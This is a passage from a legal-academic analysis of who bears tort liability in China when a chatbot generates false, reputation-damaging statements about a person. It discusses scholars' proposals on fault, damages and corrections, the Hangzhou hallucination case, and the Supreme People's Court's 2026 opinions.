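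Zhu also proposes a rule for cases in which nobody can establish whose conduct produced the false information. He would borrow from Article 1254 of the Civil Code, which covers objects that fall or are thrown from buildings. Under that article, if the person responsible cannot be found, the occupants who might have caused the injury compensate the victim. The providers and users who might have caused the false output would likewise compensate the person it concerns. Li would then be compensated even if the cause remained unclear, but Zhang could have to pay compensation for asking an innocent question.

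In his reputation article, Cheng uses the ordinary rule, under which Li must prove fault, and does not mention Article 69. Yet he bases the right to correction on Article 46 of the same statute, which places the duty to correct on personal information processors. If the provider is a processor when Li demands a correction, it is hard to see why it would stop being one when he demands damages. A defender of the ordinary rule could reply that Article 69 protects interests in personal information, while reputation has its own provisions in the Civil Code. A court would then have to separate two kinds of harm caused by the same sentence, and the burden of proof could depend on how Li's lawyer words the claim.

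According to Xu Wei, Cheng and Zeng Jungang oppose, in a separate article from 2023, awarding damages for misuse of personal information based on the mere risk of later harm, such as criminals using leaked data for fraud. That position concerns what counts as damage, so it does not settle who should prove fault when a chatbot invents a fact.

### Damages and corrective statements

Cheng does not appear to have published his promised article on causation and damage. Xu Wei has addressed both, starting from whether users believe what they read. Xu would treat false output as preliminary evidence of damage to reputation and let the provider rebut it, for instance by pointing to warnings in the chat window. OpenAI could have rebutted it easily in Walters's case, since Riehl did not believe the accusation. In Li's case, the provider would have to show that Zhang had no good reason to believe the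 answer.

Xu would not make the provider pay for harm that others cause with the output. If Zhang forwards the claim and Li loses a film role because of it, Xu would hold Zhang liable, because Article 1175 makes third parties responsible for the damage they cause. This works well when Zhang was careless or malicious, but under Cheng's rule he owes nothing if he reasonably checked the claim and still believed it. Together, the two rules would leave Li to bear the loss, even if the provider's negligence had produced the falsehood.

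A model may also generate the same claim again. Xu would compensate the victim in advance for future repetition only if it is likely and the provider cannot readily reduce the chance of it. The court would judge that likelihood as it stands at trial, with advice from technical experts, and could consider whether the system had already repeated the claim. Xu would also let a victim recover the cost of further notices after the provider has failed to act on a valid one, but not normally the cost of the first.

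Damages are hard to calculate. People do not normally license their reputation, so there is no lost fee to measure, although an actor's likeness may become worth less to advertisers. The provider's gain from one answer is usually tiny and impossible to isolate. Xu therefore expects courts to set a figure at their discretion and thinks it should generally be modest, because the provider was usually no more than negligent and few people saw the output. But harm does not always grow with the number of readers, since a person can miss out on a job because of a false answer read only by whoever was deciding whether to hire them.

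Xu would add statutory damages, which a court can award within a fixed range, to help victims who cannot prove the amount of their loss. He cites Taiwan's data protection law, which allows 500 to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars per person for each incident. Drafters of the mainland's Personal Information Protection Law rejected a suggestion of 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim because they feared enormous bills after large data breaches. Xu thinks the danger is smaller with chatbots, since false output normally appears only when someone asks and tends to concern one person at a time.

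He would seldom award damages for emotional distress. Article 1183 requires the distress to be serious, a requirement Cheng supports in his treatise, and Xu thinks most chatbot cases will not meet it. The main exception is a provider that learns of the false content and does nothing to stop it from reappearing.

Xu puts more weight on repairing the reputation itself. If the provider can, at reasonable cost, identify the users who received the false claim, he wants it to send them a correction. Conversation logs could make this possible, but providers may keep them only for a limited time. Xu reports that OpenAI's terms provided for 30 days. If the technology or privacy law prevents the provider from finding these users, it could publish the correction on a dedicated page of its website. He would not normally require an apology, since courts order apologies mostly for intentional wrongs.

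A message to the affected users suits Li's case because it reaches Zhang without telling anyone else about the supposed tax punishment. A correction on a public page could introduce the accusation to thousands of people who had never heard it. Article 1000 of the Civil Code requires such remedies to fit the manner of the wrong and the extent of its effects, so a court has reason to refuse a public correction when only a few people saw the false output.

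## Fault or product liability, and how fault is judged

Whether Li receives any money depends largely on what he has to prove about the provider. Strict liability would suit him best, since even a careful provider would have to pay. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argued in two 2024 articles for extending strict liability to some kinds of AI.

### The case for strict liability

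In *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, Cheng discusses treating AI output as a product. A product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous. To decide that for AI, he would consider the instructions supplied, the influence of other products, and the system's capacity to learn and receive updates. He would also introduce a presumption of causation.

A Chinese producer can avoid liability by proving that science could not have revealed the defect when the product went into circulation. Zheng would restrict this defence according to how risky the AI is, and would make producers keep monitoring their products. The defence would rarely help a chatbot company, because chatbots are already known to produce false information, though preventing this is difficult. A careful provider could still avoid liability if the court decided that a flaw is not unreasonably dangerous when nobody can remove it and the provider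 has warned users about it.

Zheng's other article, *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, covers harm from the use of AI in both products and services. He proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. In his view, no-fault liability for high-risk AI would compensate victims fully and distribute the technology's risks fairly. Under this scheme, Li's position would depend on how the legislature classified general chatbots. If it classified them as limited-risk, Li would not benefit from no-fault liability, but the provider would have to disprove fault.

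Cheng does not answer these arguments in his article. He describes generative AI services there as network services that need not be attached to a physical object, but only to explain why the rules for internet companies might be relevant. He comes closer to the subject in his comment on the Hangzhou hallucination case.

### The invented campus

Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes that case in detail. On 29 June 2025 the plaintiff asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, its replies still stated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. They acknowledged the error only after he supplied admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

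CTILS and Sixth Tone report that the court dismissed the claim in December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the ruling in January 2026. December seems more likely, because the judgment was already final when Zhejiang Legal Daily covered it on 28 January.

The court held that the promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as a company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model to express its own intention, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. The plaintiff also had no good reason, based on social convention or commercial practice, to rely on a randomly generated promise. Cheng reports this reasoning without objection, although he regards output as the provider's own act. The two positions are compatible because a promise binds a company through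 its actual or apparent intention to be bound, while a false accusation harms its subject whatever the company intended.

The court then classified the chatbot as a service and applied Article 1165. It gave four reasons for rejecting product liability:

- The service has no specific purpose and no practicable standard for quality inspection.
- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
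- Providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information.
- Strict liability could burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The head of the court's cross-border trade tribunal added in a published comment that a fault standard can develop along with the technology.

The point about danger is the weakest of these, because product liability does not require high danger. Chinese law has a separate form of strict liability for highly dangerous activities. A kettle is not highly dangerous, but its maker is liable if a defect causes a burn. The lack of an inspection standard is a better reason, since a court can hardly identify a defect without knowing what a sound product would have done. Yet a court deciding on fault has a similar problem when it asks what a careful provider would have done.

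Cheng and the court mean different things by control, so they disagree less than they seem to. Cheng attributes output to the provider because it has substantial control over the system's design, while the court rejected strict liability partly because providers have too little control over particular answers. But a manufacturer also controls a product's design without controlling everything that happens to the product afterwards. A supporter of strict liability could therefore accept Cheng's account of control and ask why a chatbot company should be treated more leniently than a manufacturer. One answer is the court's concern for a young industry, but that is a policy argument and will weaken as the industry matures.

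On fault, the court distinguished three duties. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning when major interests are at stake. It must also take the usual industry measures to make answers more accurate. The company displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court found that the company was not at fault. The plaintiff also had no evidence that he had lost a chance to apply or incurred extra costs, and the error had not materially affected his decision.

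His loss was in any case purely economic. The court noted that he did not allege infringement of an absolute right, meaning one that holds against everyone, so it could not find the company's conduct unlawful merely because his interests had suffered. Li's right to reputation is absolute, so he is in a better position on that point, but he would still have to prove fault to obtain damages.

In his comment on the judgment, Cheng notes that scholars disagree sharply about the standard of liability. He summarises the court's reasons for choosing fault but adds none of his own. He is more enthusiastic about how the court separated the provider's duties, calling this "of great reference value" for similar cases. He says a provider owes a duty of result for prohibited content, so it is at fault as soon as such content appears, but only a duty of conduct for accuracy, which it meets by taking reasonable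 care.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that adopt fault as the general rule. Under Article 3, judges should apply Article 1165 to harm involving AI unless a statute clearly provides for no-fault liability or presumed fault. To judge fault, they should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, the potential risks and their reach, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. They should also consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

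The exceptions are the personal information statute, which presumes fault, and product liability. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability because it directly affects people's safety and property, whereas generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone's body. Sun's view of AI products is narrower than Zheng's and would put Li's claim under the general rule of fault.

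The opinions agree with Cheng about fault but are closer to his opponents about notice. When automatically generated content infringes someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right, Article 7 makes the provider liable if it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the complainant's real identity. A user who deliberately induced the content is liable, and a provider that ignored a notice can be liable too.

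People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) reports that the drafters thought harm caused through generative AI resembled ordinary online infringement closely enough to apply the safe harbour by analogy. CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, gave a practical reason. Providers cannot know in advance what every user will type, and they generate too much content to check and block each item. The court's adjudication committee said that judges could still apply the knowledge rule to companies that ignore an obvious risk of infringement.

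Article 7 does not specify what happens if a provider was careless before anyone complained. If it is a safe harbour, as the drafters' explanation suggests, the provider would normally not be liable for the first 40 false answers about the shopkeeper. But the wording is also compatible with Cheng's approach. Article 7 makes the provider liable for "the harm caused", whereas the Civil Code's notice rule covers only additional harm, and Article 7 cites that rule only in connection with malicious users. A court could therefore treat ignoring a notice as one example of fault and apply Article 3 to earlier carelessness. Zhou's reason does not rule this out, because Cheng does not ask providers to check every answer in advance either.

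Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classifies the opinions as a judicial policy document, which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation and creates no new law. But they carry significant practical authority, so a lower court would probably need a good reason to depart from them. Providers can still lose under a fault rule. People's Court Daily mentions another hallucination case, in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges.

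### Cheng's test of fault

Article 3 lists many factors without explaining how to combine them. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"*, praises the opinions but thinks the standard for fault still needs to be more workable. Cheng's test, published six months before the opinions, has more structure.

Cheng describes three kinds of intentional wrongdoing. The first, which he considers rare, is building a system mainly to generate insults or defamation. The second is failing to act on a flaw in the system's data or design that the company knew or should have known about, and the third is failing to act on a user's misuse that it knew or should have known about. For the second and third, he relies on the duty in Article 14 of the Interim Measures to act against unlawful content and use. But that duty begins when the provider discovers the problem, and a provider that merely should have known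 about it has not discovered it. Lawyers would normally call that provider's failure negligence. Whether the failure is called intentional or negligent would seldom decide whether Li is compensated, though it could affect whether a court orders an apology.

Cheng begins his analysis of negligence with statutory duties, and he treats a breach of any of them as negligence in itself. These duties cover how providers handle training data, fine-tune models to align with human values, review content and manage users. Cheng classifies them as duties of conduct because liability depends on fault. If a provider breached its duty whenever a false sentence appeared, it would be liable for every defamatory error, which would amount to strict liability.

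His comment on the Hangzhou case is hard to reconcile with this. In it, he accepts a duty of result for content that the law prohibits, and Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits both false, harmful information and infringements of reputation. A defamatory sentence could therefore make the provider automatically at fault under the comment but not under his article. The article is the better guide to his view of Li's case because it is later and specifically about defamation, but he does not explain the difference there.

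If the provider met its statutory duties, or no duty applied, Cheng turns to Article 998 of the Civil Code, citing the civil-law scholar Wang Liming. Under that article, courts weigh factors such as the parties' occupations, the degree of fault, and the reach, purpose, manner and consequences of the conduct. Cheng also considers the existing technical level, meaning what providers could do to prevent a harmful output when it was produced. The provider was negligent if it could have prevented the false sentence about Li with suitable measures.

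Taken literally, this test would be very strict, because a provider could prevent every false statement about Li by refusing to answer questions about named people. In a copyright judgment that Cheng quotes, the court avoided this problem by also considering cost. Liang explains that the dispute concerned an AI platform where users uploaded pictures of the superhero Ultraman to train models that then generated similar images. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement. Cheng attributes the judgment to the Hangzhou Internet Court, but the case number he gives, (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong 10332, belongs to an appeal in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which sits above it.

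According to the passage he quotes, judges should consider the type of service, the state of the technology, the feasibility and cost of safer designs, the measures available and how well they work, and the effect of liability on the industry. They should also compare the provider with a reasonable provider in the same industry. The feasibility and cost of safer designs would also help decide whether a product's design was defective, so the choice between fault and product liability may matter less than it appears. However, the industry comparison could excuse a provider for omitting a precaution that every company neglects. Cheng's own wording is stricter on that point because it refers to what the provider could have done.

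None of this matters if Li only wants an order under Article 995 to stop the false output. Cheng reasons that reputation is an absolute right. An order to stop corrects the provider's conduct from now on, but damages need a further justification because they make the provider pay for what has already happened. Li may not have to wait for a full trial either. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that, under Article 8 of the opinions, courts can order AI providers to take prompt measures when delay would cause harm that is hard to repair.

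### Web search and invented links

Cheng expects more of a provider when its chatbot searches the web. Without a search, the model relies on its parameters, the numerical values it acquired in training, and is more likely to hallucinate. The court should then consider how hard it is to eliminate hallucinations with existing technology. When the chatbot does search, the provider resembles someone who republishes other people's material, so it has to make the reasonable check that Article 1026 describes.

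Suppose Zhang asks a chatbot with web search on about Li's taxes, and it answers that the authorities punished Li. If the answer links to a real news report that contains this error, Cheng would not find the provider negligent, because providers cannot verify everything on the internet and Li's real complaint is against the news site. Cheng would find negligence if the link is invented, or if the answer contains a quotation or claim that appears in no accessible online source.

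This last rule treats the output itself as showing carelessness, which is unusual for a test based on conduct. The rule is easiest to defend for links, because software can quickly check whether an address exists. Checking whether a claim appears anywhere online is harder, but the provider can at least compare the answer with the pages its system retrieved.

Cheng does not discuss a chatbot that links to a real page that does not support its claim. Suppose the chatbot says that Li was punished, but the linked page reports that the authorities investigated him and cleared him. Cheng says that a provider has taken due care if it supplies a real, working address as supporting evidence, which might seem to protect the provider here. But his other rule makes a provider negligent if the claim has no online source, which would be the case if no page said that Li was punished. If an obscure blog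 made the accusation, that rule would no longer apply, even though the chatbot never used the blog.

The better solution is to require that the linked page support the sentence. Cheng's phrase "supporting evidence" allows this reading. So does his reason for protecting providers, which is to spare them the burden of investigating whether web pages are true. Comparing an answer with a page the system has already retrieved takes much less work. Without this requirement, a provider could gain protection by attaching a genuine but irrelevant link, which might also make users more likely to believe the answer.

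His lenient treatment of answers without a search has a similar problem. It makes sense when the user left search off. But if the provider's software makes that choice, or the provider offers no search, then not searching is part of the provider's own conduct. The Hangzhou court counted retrieval as a sign of care, so a court could ask why a provider did not use retrieval for a question about whether a named person had broken the law.

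### Proving fault inside a closed system

Li can use an invented link as evidence of carelessness because he can see it, but most other carelessness happens inside the company. To show that the provider neglected its labelling rules or released a model despite poor test results, he would need records that only the provider or developer has. Cheng treats breach of a statutory duty as negligence, so Li would not have to argue about what a careful company would have done, but he would still have to discover the breach. Cheng leaves the burden of proof with the victim and proposes no way to lighten it.

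The Ultraman passage is more favourable to victims than Cheng's own statement of the rule. Under it, a provider is not at fault if it *can prove* that ordinary care in its industry would hardly have revealed the infringement, or that it took the measures that technology allowed at the time. Otherwise, the court should find it at fault. In practice, the provider has to explain its precautions, which comes close to presumed fault. Cheng quotes the passage to support his technical standard and does not comment on what it implies about proof.

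The opinions divide the burden of proof more explicitly in copyright cases. According to China Youth Daily, the copyright owner must show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the source of its training data, the training process and how the model operates. Li Jian, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, justified this on the grounds that the technology is complex and opaque and outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. The rule was written for copyright, although victims of defamation have the same difficulty obtaining evidence.

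Other procedural rules could help them. Article 17 of the opinions requires courts to guide the parties in producing evidence and to use experts where technical questions arise. Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) highlights a rule on withheld evidence. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material is unfavourable to that party. Li could ask for the records of the provider's labelling checks, for example. If the provider refused without good reason, the judge could accept Li's claim that the records would show inadequate checks, though Li might still have to connect the bad labels to the false sentence.

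This would protect a careful provider that keeps good records and is willing to disclose them. It works less well against a start-up that rents its model, since the start-up can truthfully say it has no training records. Li would then have to seek them from the developer, and he and Zhang may never have dealt with that company.
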